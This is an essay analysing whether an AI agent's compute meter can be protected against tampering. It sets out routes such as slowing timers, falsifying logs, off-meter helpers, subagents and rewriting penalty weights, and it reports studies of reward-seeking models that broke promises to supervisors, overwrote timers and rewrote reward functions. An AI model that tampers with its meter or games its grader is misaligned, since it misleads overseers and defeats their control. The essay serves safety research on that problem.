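# Can an AI agent's compute meter be made tamper-proof?

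## Why penalise an agent's computation, and how it would be metered

A compute meter is a clock, counter or sensor that measures how much computation an AI agent uses. Engineers mostly use such meters to keep costs down. Some AI safety researchers would also use them to penalise computation. If an agent loses reward for every unit on the meter, it has a reason to stop searching once it has a decent plan, perhaps before it finds an extreme one. The scheme depends on the meter tracking the computation the agent actually uses, and an agent that can act on the machine holding the meter may find it easier to change the reading than to compute less.

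Designers hope the penalty will produce mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to score slightly higher. The standard example, from the LessWrong wiki entry *Mild optimization*, is an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) poses the related problem of building a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything else within its reach into pink cars.

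An agent with a limited goal can still have reason to take drastic measures. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It will then rank a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and it might rank painting a few million spare cars, in case something happens to the first, above both. Setting a threshold doesn't fully solve this problem. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success can choose a modest plan, but it can also choose to paint the millions of cars.

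Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed mild optimization among the open problems of AI safety. They wanted formal models of systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder", but it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, so it was not clear how to penalise too much of it. Some rough versions of mild optimization already existed. Game designers limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, and machine-learning engineers stop training early to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. In both cases, someone has to choose the limit beforehand.

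A penalty on computation gets around the measurement problem by using something measurable as a stand-in. Searching for a better plan uses computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pink car is worth 100 points and the agent's first workable plan has a 99 per cent chance of success, so it expects 99 points. Another hour of search would find a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance, worth 0.9 points more. Without a penalty, the agent searches for the extra 0.9 points, then for the next 0.09, and so on for as long as any improvement remains. If the hour carries a 2-point penalty, the agent stops searching and paints the car. It is still maximising its total score, but more search would now lower that score.

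It is less certain that this makes an agent mild in the intended sense. An agent that thinks little takes the first good plan it finds, and that plan could be drastic. Taylor and colleagues made this point about thresholds. An AI that must make some large number of paper clips might first consider "make as many as physically possible" and find that this plan meets the threshold. According to *Mild optimization*, a clever enough agent that wants to save effort may also build a second AI to do the work, and the result isn't mild if the second AI optimizes hard. A penalty on the first agent's computation encourages this unless the meter also counts the second AI's computation.

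### The objective, and the difference between use and reading

Reward is the number that a designer's scoring procedure assigns to an agent's conduct, and training pushes the agent towards conduct that scores higher. A policy is the rule by which an agent goes from what it observes to what it does. With a charge for computation, the agent's best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

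reward = task value − λ × m

where m is the reading, the number that the meter reports, and λ is the penalty weight, the amount of reward the agent loses per unit of reading.

In a few cases λ has a natural value. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps a solar panel pointed at the sun. The program runs on the panel's power, so subtracting the power it uses from the power the panel gathers gives the power left for the grid, which is what the owner cares about. More often nobody knows how much processor time a better answer is worth, and the designer has to pick λ by hand.

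The formula contains the reading. It does not contain true use, written c, which is the computation that the agent actually spends. What connects the two is the meter:

m = f(c, θ)

Here θ is the meter state, which is everything about the meter that determines how use becomes a reading, such as a clock's speed, a counter's starting value, or the list of programs the meter covers. While θ stays as the designer left it, the agent can lower m only by lowering c. But if a clock runs at half speed, 40 seconds of computing produce a reading of 20, and the agent's penalty is 20λ. Meter tampering is changing the meter state so that the reading no longer tracks use as designed.

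Many textbook models of decision-making place the agent outside its environment. The agent receives observations and sends back actions, but its deliberation takes no time and has no physical location, so the question of metering it doesn't arise. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process inside the environment it acts on, such as a program running on a chip in a data centre. This process takes time and draws power, which an instrument can measure, so it is possible to penalise the agent for its computation. However, the instrument is in the same environment, where the agent's actions could affect it.

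### Kinds of meter

Designers have several quantities to choose from, and the choice largely settles who computes the reading and where.

| Meter | What it measures | Who computes the reading | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | Elapsed time | An operating system or a timing program | On the agent's own machine or on a separate server |
| Operation counter | Steps, decisions or arithmetic operations | The program that trains or runs the agent | In that program's memory |
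| Token count | Fragments of text that a language model reads and writes | The software that serves the model | On the model's server, often apart from the machine where the agent's tools run |
| Energy sensor | Electrical energy | A circuit, with software that passes on its value | On the chip, the circuit board or the power line |
| Provider's bill | Money owed for use | The company that rents out the model or the machine | In the company's accounts |

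Each of these is an imperfect measure of c even when nobody tampers with it. For a language model that calls tools (outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter), *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the total time for a task as the time the model spends generating text plus the time its tools take to respond. A short chain of reasoning with one slow tool can therefore take longer than a long chain with fast ones. A token count leaves out the tool's work, so when an agent hands a huge calculation to a program, the count includes only the short request and whatever comes back. Wall-clock time includes the wait for the tool, but it doesn't show how many processors were running.

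Orenstein and colleagues considered measuring computation in seconds or watt-hours but chose to count decisions, because a count does not vary with the hardware or software and correlates directly with the number of arithmetic operations. The correlation holds as long as every decision takes about the same number of operations. They suggest that future agents might choose between a larger and a smaller neural network from moment to moment, and a plain count of decisions would penalise both equally.

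How easily an agent can tamper with a meter depends more on where the meter is than on the unit it uses. A clock on the machine where the agent runs its own code is normally much easier to reach than a provider's accounts. But if a remote meter calculates usage from reports sent by the agent's machine, the agent may still be able to tamper with the reports on that machine.

### Systems that already count their computation

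Researchers have used penalties of this kind for a decade, for efficiency. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Such networks ordinarily make one update per item, but Graves let them make several. After each update, an extra output unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves to the next item once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. He observed that without a penalty, the network tends to "ponder" each item for as long as it can, since this delays the risk of error. He therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is the number of updates plus a fractional remainder, all multiplied by a weight τ, which corresponds to λ. He included the remainder because the number of updates changes only in jumps,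 and gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

In one of Graves's tests, the network had to determine whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd or even number of ones. With a single update per item, the networks were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With extra updates available and τ at 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5 per cent. Graves found that the behaviour was quite sensitive to τ and saw no obvious way to choose its value. *PonderNet* (2021), a successor method, makes the same criticism and adds that the gradient of the penalty is biased because it passes through only the last update. Its own training rule does not explicitly minimise the number of updates.

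The network has no action that alters the training program's count, but a footnote in Graves's paper records something close to an evasion. In a variant of the method, he treated the output unit's numbers as probabilities of halting and penalised the expected number of updates, whereas the main version penalises the total. The networks learned to "cheat", in his word. To illustrate the pattern he describes with invented figures, suppose the first number is 0.98, just short of the threshold, the next eight are 0, and the tenth is 1. The expected number of updates is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.18, but the network carries out all ten. The tenth update has a weight of only 0.02 in the final blend, but the networks made its values so large that it dominated anyway. The meter state was unaltered, but the formula f was a poor one and the network supplied its inputs, so ordinary training found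 a way to keep the penalty low while still using the extra computation.

The agents of Orenstein and colleagues are closer to the case that concerns safety researchers, since they act in an environment, here Atari video games, and lose reward for making decisions. The baseline is DQN, a well-known learning algorithm that here makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second. Their variant, Compute DQN, chooses a move and whether to hold it for one, two, four or eight of those intervals before deciding again. Each decision deducts a fixed amount of reward, and holding a move deducts nothing. The researchers set the penalty separately for each game, at the average reward per time step that DQN had earned there.

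With the same training budget of 40 million decisions, Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second across 46 games, a reduction the researchers put at a factor of 3.4. It also scored better than DQN on 75 per cent of the games. The researchers do not claim that using less compute in itself improved the scores, because holding a move longer may help an agent explore, and the same number of decisions let Compute DQN see more of each game. The agent seems to decide less often because of the penalty. When the researchers varied the penalty in three games from a tenth of the standard level to ten times that level, higher penalties led to fewer decisions. In Pong, the agent tended to decide more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once the ball was on its way back.

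Penalising computation also has drawbacks. In Breakout, the decision rate halved within the first million decisions, before the agent had learned to play well. While its decisions earned no points, the agent did best by making fewer of them. The rate rose again only as the agent became skilled enough for its decisions to justify the penalty. At the highest penalties, the agents in Breakout and Asterix accepted lower scores to reduce computation.

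The training program keeps the count and subtracts the penalty. The agent chooses only a joystick move and a duration, so it can't alter the counter directly. It seems safe to infer that it could lower the count only by deciding less often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents respond to an intact meter, but it doesn't show what they would do with one they could alter.

*Timely Machine* lets a language model consult the meter. Ma and colleagues gave models a tool called get_duration(), which returns the seconds elapsed, and told them to finish within a limit. In one example, a model has 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem, checks the timer at 0.54 and 1.36 seconds, and answers with time to spare. After training with such a timer, their 8-billion-parameter model finished 53.3 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems on time when allowed three quarters of its usual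 time, compared with 30 per cent for the model they started from.

Unlike the penalised objective above, this system's reward gives nothing for a late answer and gives a correct answer within the limit a bonus that grows with the share of the time used. A model that could set the timer would therefore get the most reward by making it read exactly the limit, whereas an agent penalised for each second would prefer a reading of zero. The timer is also a working example of how a reading can differ from actual use. During training, it multiplies the real elapsed time by a coefficient and adds random noise, so that the model learns to cope with faster and slower machines. The researchers set this coefficient, which belongs to θ, for a good purpose, but anyone else who could set it would also control the reading.

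For the mathematics problems, a dedicated service runs a timer for each problem, and the model can only call it to ask for the time. The design lets the model read the meter but not write to it. Protection is less clear for the machine-learning tasks, where the model writes programs, a separate service executes them, and a timer records how long they take. Ma and colleagues do not discuss whether such a program could interfere with its timer, which would depend on how well the service isolates the timer from the program.

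That last arrangement resembles how many agents work today. They write code and run it on machines that may also hold the clock. An agent in that position can lower its penalty by computing less, but it may also be able to lower it by changing the meter, and then compute as much as it likes.

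## What counts as tampering with the meter

An agent can lower its penalty in several ways, most of them without altering the meter. Suppose a designer penalizes the agent 1 point per second, measured by a timer that runs whenever the agent's program is active on its own machine. If the agent's job takes one processor 40 seconds, the penalty should be 40 points, but the agent can reduce it to 20 in at least five ways.

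| Route | What the agent does | Processor-seconds used | Reading | Points per unit of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using less computation | Stops searching halfway | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Off-meter computation | Sends half the job to another machine and sleeps until the result comes back | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Exploiting the unit | Splits the job between two processors on its own machine | 40 | 20 | 1 |
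| Rewriting the penalty | Halves λ | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Meter tampering | Slows the timer to half speed | 40 | 20 | 1 |

Only the agent that stops halfway does what the designer wanted. Four of the five readings are 20, so we can't tell from the reading alone whether an agent honestly saved compute or slowed the timer. The ways of evading the meter also need different fixes. A timer that covers the other machine would include the work sent there, and a meter that counts processor-seconds would include all the work in a job split across processors. Neither fix helps if the agent can slow the timer or edit λ.

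### The definition

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines a closely related kind of tampering, in which an agent interferes with the information its reward function receives. In one example, an agent on a simulated board earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds visible there through the same camera the agent uses. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture by stepping on a certain tile. It earns the most by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

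In their notation, the observation is O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ determines how task-relevant features appear in the observation. Some variation in Θ is harmless, such as the change in view when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside the range the designer intended.

For a compute meter, the feature that matters is true use, c. The reading m is the observation, and the meter state θ corresponds to Θ. An agent therefore tampers with its meter if its actions move θ outside the designer's intended range and m = f(c, θ) no longer follows c as designed. If a clock drifts and the agent didn't cause it, the clock is faulty but the agent has not tampered with it.

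Tampering changes the relation between the compute an agent uses and the meter's reading, so a low reading alone doesn't prove it. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely define such a relation by what would happen to the observation (here, the reading) if someone intervened on the feature (here, compute use). An engineer can try this on a meter by running ten extra seconds of known work. An intact timer goes up by ten seconds, and the half-speed timer goes up by five. If the reading was low only because the agent stopped early, the timer would still go up by ten.

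The relation also has to be between the reading and the computation, not just between the reading and whatever the sensor directly detects. If an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. Similarly, suppose a designer estimates computation from a chip's temperature, and the agent turns up the cooling fan. The thermometer still gives the correct temperature, but each second of computing now warms the chip less. This is tampering unless the designer allowed for the fan.

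An agent can also alter the record of a correct measurement. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies programs that repeatedly rewrite the code they run in. In one example, an edit overwrites a computed accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it. The paper distinguishes the validity of a measurement from the fidelity of the record. Slowing a timer makes the measurement itself invalid, while changing a log entry from 40 to 20 makes the record inaccurate. Both count as meter tampering because the penalty depends on the final recorded number.

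Rewriting λ, or the rule that applies it, is different from tampering with the meter. Everitt and colleagues call it reward function tampering and treat it separately from tampering with the function's input, a division that *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses. Tampering with the rule is also easier for a designer to check for. The rule takes a number as its input, so a designer can feed it any reading and see whether it deducts λ times that reading. The meter's input is a physical process, so checking it at 40 seconds of computing requires running 40 seconds of computing.

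Exploiting the unit is a form of what the literature calls gaming, in which the agent finds something that the scoring rule rates too generously, without changing how the rule gets its information. Graves's networks did this when they kept the expected number of updates low and ran many updates anyway. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models reason under a shared budget, shows that the opportunity for gaming depends heavily on how the designer counts computation. A command counts as one unit if it does computation for solving or checking a problem, and as zero if it only inspects the environment or records an answer. A short calculation and a long one count the same, so an agent could save units by packing its work into one large command, even with the counter working exactly as designed.

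It isn't always clear whether a compute meter has a bad unit or is poorly protected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed scoring and an environment with too few constraints, and calls the boundary fuzzy because scoring and environment together specify the task. For a compute meter, the boundary depends on what the designer intended and what belongs to the agent.

### Cases that depend on the designer's intentions

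Everitt and colleagues point out that a model of an environment is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone first has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it was supposed to work. The same is true of a meter. Even slowing the clock, the plainest example of tampering, can be legitimate. Operating systems routinely speed up or slow down their clocks slightly to match a time server, and an agent that requests such a correction keeps θ within its intended range.

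A range of acceptable values can miss some tampering. Suppose a designer scales a timer's seconds by a coefficient, as in *Timely Machine*, and accepts any value from 0.8 to 1.2, expecting the coefficient to vary at random. An agent that always sets it to 0.8 stays within the range, so under the definition it hasn't tampered. To rule this out, the designer also has to specify how the coefficient is chosen.

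An agent may also start work before the timer starts. Suppose the timer starts when a task arrives, and the agent has spent the previous hour working out answers to the tasks it expects. This isn't tampering, because the timer is intact. Whether it is off-meter computation depends on what the designer wanted the meter to count. The early work would suit a designer who wants quick replies, but not one who wants the agent to search less, since the timer missed an hour of searching. If the agent instead holds back the signal that starts the timer, it has changed θ, and that is tampering.

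Lowering numerical precision is usually an honest saving. A neural network can often run on 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which tends to be faster and use less energy. The switch doesn't change θ. If the designer wants to save energy, the agent has done what the designer intended. But if the designer uses energy as a proxy for how many options the agent examines, the agent is exploiting the unit, because it can now examine more options for the same penalty. A meter that counts only 32-bit operations misses the 8-bit work entirely.

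A power-saving mode can reduce both energy use and the accuracy of the meter's reading. For example, a task that normally takes 100 joules might take 80 in power-saving mode, while a shift in the sensor's calibration makes it report 60. Half of the 40-joule drop in the reading is then an error. If the designer tested the mode and accepted the error, θ is still within its intended range. Otherwise the agent has tampered, even if it entered the mode only to save power. This rule may seem harsh, but it ignores motive because a motive is much harder to inspect than a sensor. Wang and colleagues similarly require that auditors be able to classify a case by comparing the system before and after the change, without asking what the model intended or whether it benefited.

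The agent may also persuade an operator to recalibrate the sensor. Everitt and colleagues describe a parallel case, in which an agent influences the feedback that updates its reward function. If the agent correctly reports that the sensor reads too high, recalibration brings θ back into the intended range. If the agent lies or is mistaken, recalibration moves θ out of that range, and the agent has caused the change. If the operator comes to believe, after talking to the agent, that a looser calibration is good enough, it is unclear whether θ has left the intended range or the range itself has moved. A designer can settle this by fixing the range beforehand, for instance by requiring the sensor to agree with a known load after any recalibration. If the agent persuades the operator to lower λ instead, it has influenced the penalty rule and not the meter.

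### Cases that depend on where the agent ends

Suppose the agent starts a helper process, gives it the hard part of the job and waits. If "the agent" means only the original process, its true use has fallen. If the term also covers everything that process starts, true use is unchanged and the meter misses the helper's share. Starting the helper leaves the meter intact under either definition. The agent tampers only if the designer built the meter to track helpers and the agent stops it from doing so, for example by deleting the helper from the list of programs the meter covers.

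A successor agent raises the same question, since an agent can write its own replacement and shut down. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an essay on penalties for thinking, describes how hard it is to decide which thinking to count. The penalty should cover the thinking of the agent's delegates and successors, but not all future human thinking. A rule that counts every computation the agent's actions bring about would heavily penalize a report that sets fifty engineers thinking. But if the rule counts only the programs the agent launches, the agent could avoid the penalty by asking a person to launch one.

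If the designer controls how agents delegate, a budget can set the boundary. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what AI agents spend, requires that the helpers' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts the parent's own spending, so a parent with 100 units that uses 30 can give its helpers at most 70 in total. Each helper divides its share under the same rule. The paper proves by induction that the whole tree can't spend more than the original 100, however often the agents retry, as long as a tracker holds each agent to its own budget.

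Such accounts can go wrong without any tampering. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator with a budget of two paid actions that gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its unit. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so A's controller assumes A has died and refunds the unit. B spends the refund, and then A's payment goes through after all. The workers have carried out three paid actions on a budget of two, although every allocation looked right when it was made. If A had held back the reply on purpose to trigger the refund, it would have tampered with the accounts.

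Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping A's unit reserved until there is trusted evidence of what happened to the payment. Their guarantee covers only actions that go through a gateway, a program that checks each one against the budget. If a helper computes on a machine outside the gateway, these accounts don't record that computation. Zhu and Wang also note that *Agent Contracts* checks usage between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it used.

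### Whether a different quantity would help

A charge for seconds on one machine gives the agent a reason to use another machine. A designer might avoid this by charging for something that delegation can't hide. In 2019 Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed charging for physical time. Her agent maximises

U(T) − λT

where T is the time since the agent started optimizing and U(T) is a score for the state of the world at that moment. The score has an upper and a lower limit, and λ is now the penalty per unit of time. The agent chooses T as part of its plan. Linsefors left the choice to the agent because designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being worth its cost.

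The limits on U also limit how long the agent will continue. If it stops at once, it gets at least U_min. If it continues until T, it gets at most U_max − λT. It therefore has no reason to choose a stopping time later than

T_max = (U_max − U_min) / λ

If the score runs from 0 to 100 and each hour costs 2 points, the agent will stop within 50 hours.

Linsefors preferred physical time to clock ticks or operation counts, though she called this only an intuition. Physical time passes while the agent thinks and while it acts, so the penalty covers both. It also passes while a helper works, so she considered it robust under delegation. An agent that slept for 20 seconds while another machine did half its job would still be penalized for those 20 seconds.

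*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a drawback of penalising thought and action together, at least when the penalty is on computation. The penalty then affects both which plan is best and how long the agent searches for one, and the designer can't adjust the two effects separately. A time penalty also biases the agent towards haste. One reader of Linsefors's proposal imagined an AI that wants a widget and could order the parts through normal channels, which takes a few weeks, but could get the widget sooner by seizing nuclear weapons and threatening the world until the factory worked around the clock. The time penalty is also the same whether one helper or a thousand work for an hour, so the agent has a reason to recruit more helpers.

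Another reader objected that the agent could create a powerful subagent and then turn itself off almost immediately. This would benefit the agent if U gives a high score to a world where success is merely on its way. The agent would get that score as soon as the subagent was running, and the subagent's later work would add no penalty. The same reader suggested rewarding only past achievements. The agent would then earn nothing by turning itself off right after starting the subagent, because the subagent would not have painted any cars yet.

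That reply seems to deal with the early exit, but a fast subagent could still do the work before T and keep running afterwards. Linsefors considered adding a reward for being switched off at T. Her best definition of "switched off" was that a person shown the state of the world at T would agree that the AI, its subagents and its successors were all off. That person would still have to decide what counts as part of the agent.

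A comment on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes charging for negentropy instead of computation time or energy, and claims this would make the system "genuinely bounded". Negentropy measures how far a physical system is from complete disorder, and everything that does useful work, including a computer, uses some of it up. Energy is conserved, so a chip turns electricity into an equal amount of heat but loses the capacity to do anything useful with it. Charging for negentropy is attractive because helpers use it up wherever they run, and a thousand helpers use more than one does.

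The comment doesn't explain why the bound would hold, and physics supports it only in part. Erasing a bit of memory releases a minimum amount of heat, but a computer that erased nothing could in principle run while releasing almost none. Present-day chips release far more than the minimum, so in practice an agent's computation would still use up a substantial amount of negentropy. The designer would also have to specify which losses count as the agent's, since the sun uses up far more negentropy than any data centre.

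Physical time and negentropy would each make some off-meter computation harder, but neither protects θ. In theory, the agent maximises U(T) − λT, where T is the actual elapsed time, but the program that calculates its reward has to read T from a clock. Negentropy would be harder to measure, because an engineer would have to infer it from temperature, power and heat flow, each with its own sensor. An agent that can reach the clock or any of these sensors may be able to alter it. Slowing the clock to half speed would turn the 50-hour limit into 100 hours, and stopping it would remove the limit.

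## Why an agent might tamper: the argument and its premises

An agent that can slow its clock may still have no reason to. Researchers look for such reasons with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. A square is a decision the agent makes. A diamond is a utility, a number whose expected total the agent tries to maximize. Circles, called chance nodes, are everything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one node can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows forwards.

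Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew such graphs for a dozen or so proposed AI designs. A simple one for a metered agent has one square, for the agent's action, and circles for true use, meter state and reading. One diamond holds the penalty, and another holds the value of the finished task. Two directed paths run from the action to the penalty:

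action → true use → reading → penalty

action → meter state → reading → penalty

The designer wants the agent to lower its penalty along the upper path, by computing less, while tampering lowers it along the lower path. True use also has an arrow to task value, because more computing usually produces better work, but meter state does not. An agent that slows the clock therefore keeps all the task value it might lose by computing less.

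In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. In a causal diagram, where arrows represent direct effects, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. If an engineer moves the clock to a machine the agent can't affect, the arrow from action to meter state disappears. No path from the action then runs through the meter state, so altering it can't be an instrumental goal, however capable the agent is. This conclusion holds only if the diagram is accurate. If the engineer overlooked a network connection to that machine, the agent's action can still affect the meter state.

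A diagram can't prove that an instrumental goal is present. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but the effect may be zero or in the wrong direction. Suppose the designer penalizes only the time beyond 60 seconds and the job takes 40 seconds. Both paths are in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by slowing the clock.

The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into variables. A coarser diagram might combine true use and meter state in one circle labelled "state of the machine". It would be accurate, but the two paths would merge, so nobody could use it to tell saving compute from tampering with the meter.

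### The argument

The case for expecting tampering needs five premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions for expected reward.
2. The penalty depends on the reading.
3. The agent can lower the reading without lowering its true use.
4. Doing so costs the agent less than it saves.
5. The agent can find a way to do it.

If all five premises hold, the agent does better by tampering than by leaving the meter alone. That doesn't mean it will tamper, because another option might be even better for it, such as sending the work to a machine the meter doesn't cover.

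The diagram is relevant only to premises 2 and 3, which a missing arrow can rule out. It does not show how large the saving would be. Whether the agent responds to the incentive depends on its training and on what it knows.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the first premise, that an agent trained with reward will end up wanting reward. Turner argues that training uses reward to adjust the agent's network, which makes whatever the network was doing before a high reward more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot was attending to trash and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to put trash in bins. The robot may later work out what the button does, but pressing it would only train the robot to press buttons, and nothing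 in its training so far gives it a reason to want that.

A metered agent trained in this way might learn a habit of stopping once it has a workable plan, without acquiring any goal that involves the clock.

Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies high reward. While the meter is intact, low use and low readings go together, so training doesn't favor an agent that pursues low readings over one that pursues low use, or the reverse. Turner's objection therefore leaves the first premise unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

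Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it predict the results of its actions. Some agents do make such predictions, and choose by comparing the reward they expect from each plan. If such an agent subtracts λ times the predicted meter reading from the value of every plan, it satisfies the first premise by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

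Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models. He had argued that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before this kind of training begins. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes that he missed this and calls reward optimization more likely than he thought in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To refute him, a model would have to prefer reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead a Claude model to rewrite its own reward function. By his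 count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Newer evidence makes the premise look stronger, at least in a weak form. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task.

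| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader wanted results therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty changed it a great deal. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users' and leadership's preferences and left the grader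 out, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

This falls short of Turner's test. The model that broke its promise finished the task and pleased the grader at once, so it never had to choose between the task and the grader's approval, and it had no way to alter the grader. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. That distinction may not matter much for a compute meter, because a model that adjusts its behavior to whatever it believes the grader rewards has a motive to produce low readings once it believes the grader rewards them.

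The argument also works with a weaker first premise. A commenter on Turner's follow-up described a model that was supposed to minimize the time a function took and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. Another commenter replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera", which matches the definition of meter tampering. A model that treats a low reported time as the task could do this without caring about reward. A third commenter suggested that models like o3 do want to solve "the task", but understand it as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

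Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other aims closely related to reward. One is influence in deployment, where an agent might want developers to select it for use even if that means giving up reward. Such an agent has a reason to falsify its meter reading if developers choose the model with the lowest reported compute use, but it also has a reason to leave the meter alone if it expects them to discard any model caught tampering. A weaker first premise would be that the agent chooses its actions for the sake of something that a lower reading improves. Turner's objection has much less force against that version, though the premise still wouldn't cover a model that has only learned to stop early.

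### Whether the reading gives the agent a reason to tamper

Designers usually apply a penalty during training. Once they deploy the agent with its network frozen, they may compute no reward at all, so the meter reading no longer affects any reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" in this case. The agent may still act as though it were optimizing its training reward, and the old incentives then still predict what it does. Turning off the penalty at deployment is therefore not a dependable way to remove the motive to tamper. It would work on an agent that checks whether a penalty applies, but it might not work on one that learned to lower readings wherever it finds a meter.

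The third premise needs a small correction because tampering takes computation. Suppose a job takes 40 seconds and the agent first spends 2 seconds slowing the clock to half speed. Its true use rises to 42 seconds, while the reading falls to 22. So the agent has to lower the reading by some means other than lowering its use, but it doesn't have to hold its use constant.

Whether tampering benefits the agent overall depends on λ, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. Tampering can also hurt the agent in a less obvious way, because the agent may need an accurate meter, for example to plan its work around a deadline. Suppose its answer is worthless after 60 seconds by the customer's clock. If the agent has slowed its own clock to half speed, that clock will read 30 seconds when the deadline passes, and an agent that relies on it will be late.

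The diagram shows this use of the meter as a dotted arrow from the reading to the agent's next action, which leads in turn to task value. According to Everitt and colleagues, if every path from an observation to reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. An agent that used its clock for planning and faced no penalty would therefore have reason to keep the clock accurate, or even to improve it. The penalty adds a path that bypasses the agent's later actions, so the agent also has a reason to make the reading low.

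If the designer computes the penalty from a separate sensor, the agent no longer has a reason to keep that sensor accurate. It can falsify the sensor and still keep its own clock accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that the net incentive to tamper is stronger in this set-up. This is a drawback of a separate meter, which is otherwise attractive because it can sit further from the agent.

Even with a shared meter, the protection is probably weaker for a clock than for a camera. In the diamond-collecting example, fake diamonds hide what is behind them, and the agent can see clearly again only by removing them and giving up the extra reward. But an agent that has halved the speed of its clock can double every reading to get the right time. The agent loses information only if the tampering destroys that information, for instance by freezing the clock at zero, and even then it might keep its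 own count.

### Whether the agent would find the option

An agent can't gain reward by tampering if it never considers tampering. If the clock was out of reach throughout training, no training episode can have rewarded the agent for slowing it. Some textbook proofs guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, which is a tampering policy if tampering yields the most reward, but these proofs assume that the agent explores enough to try every action. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything at least once would quickly destroy itself. He advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing the button would do.

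This is a good objection for an agent that learns only from its own trials, but only if it has never tampered with the clock. If such an agent once slowed the clock by accident, training would strengthen whatever led up to the accident, and the agent could acquire the habit without understanding it.

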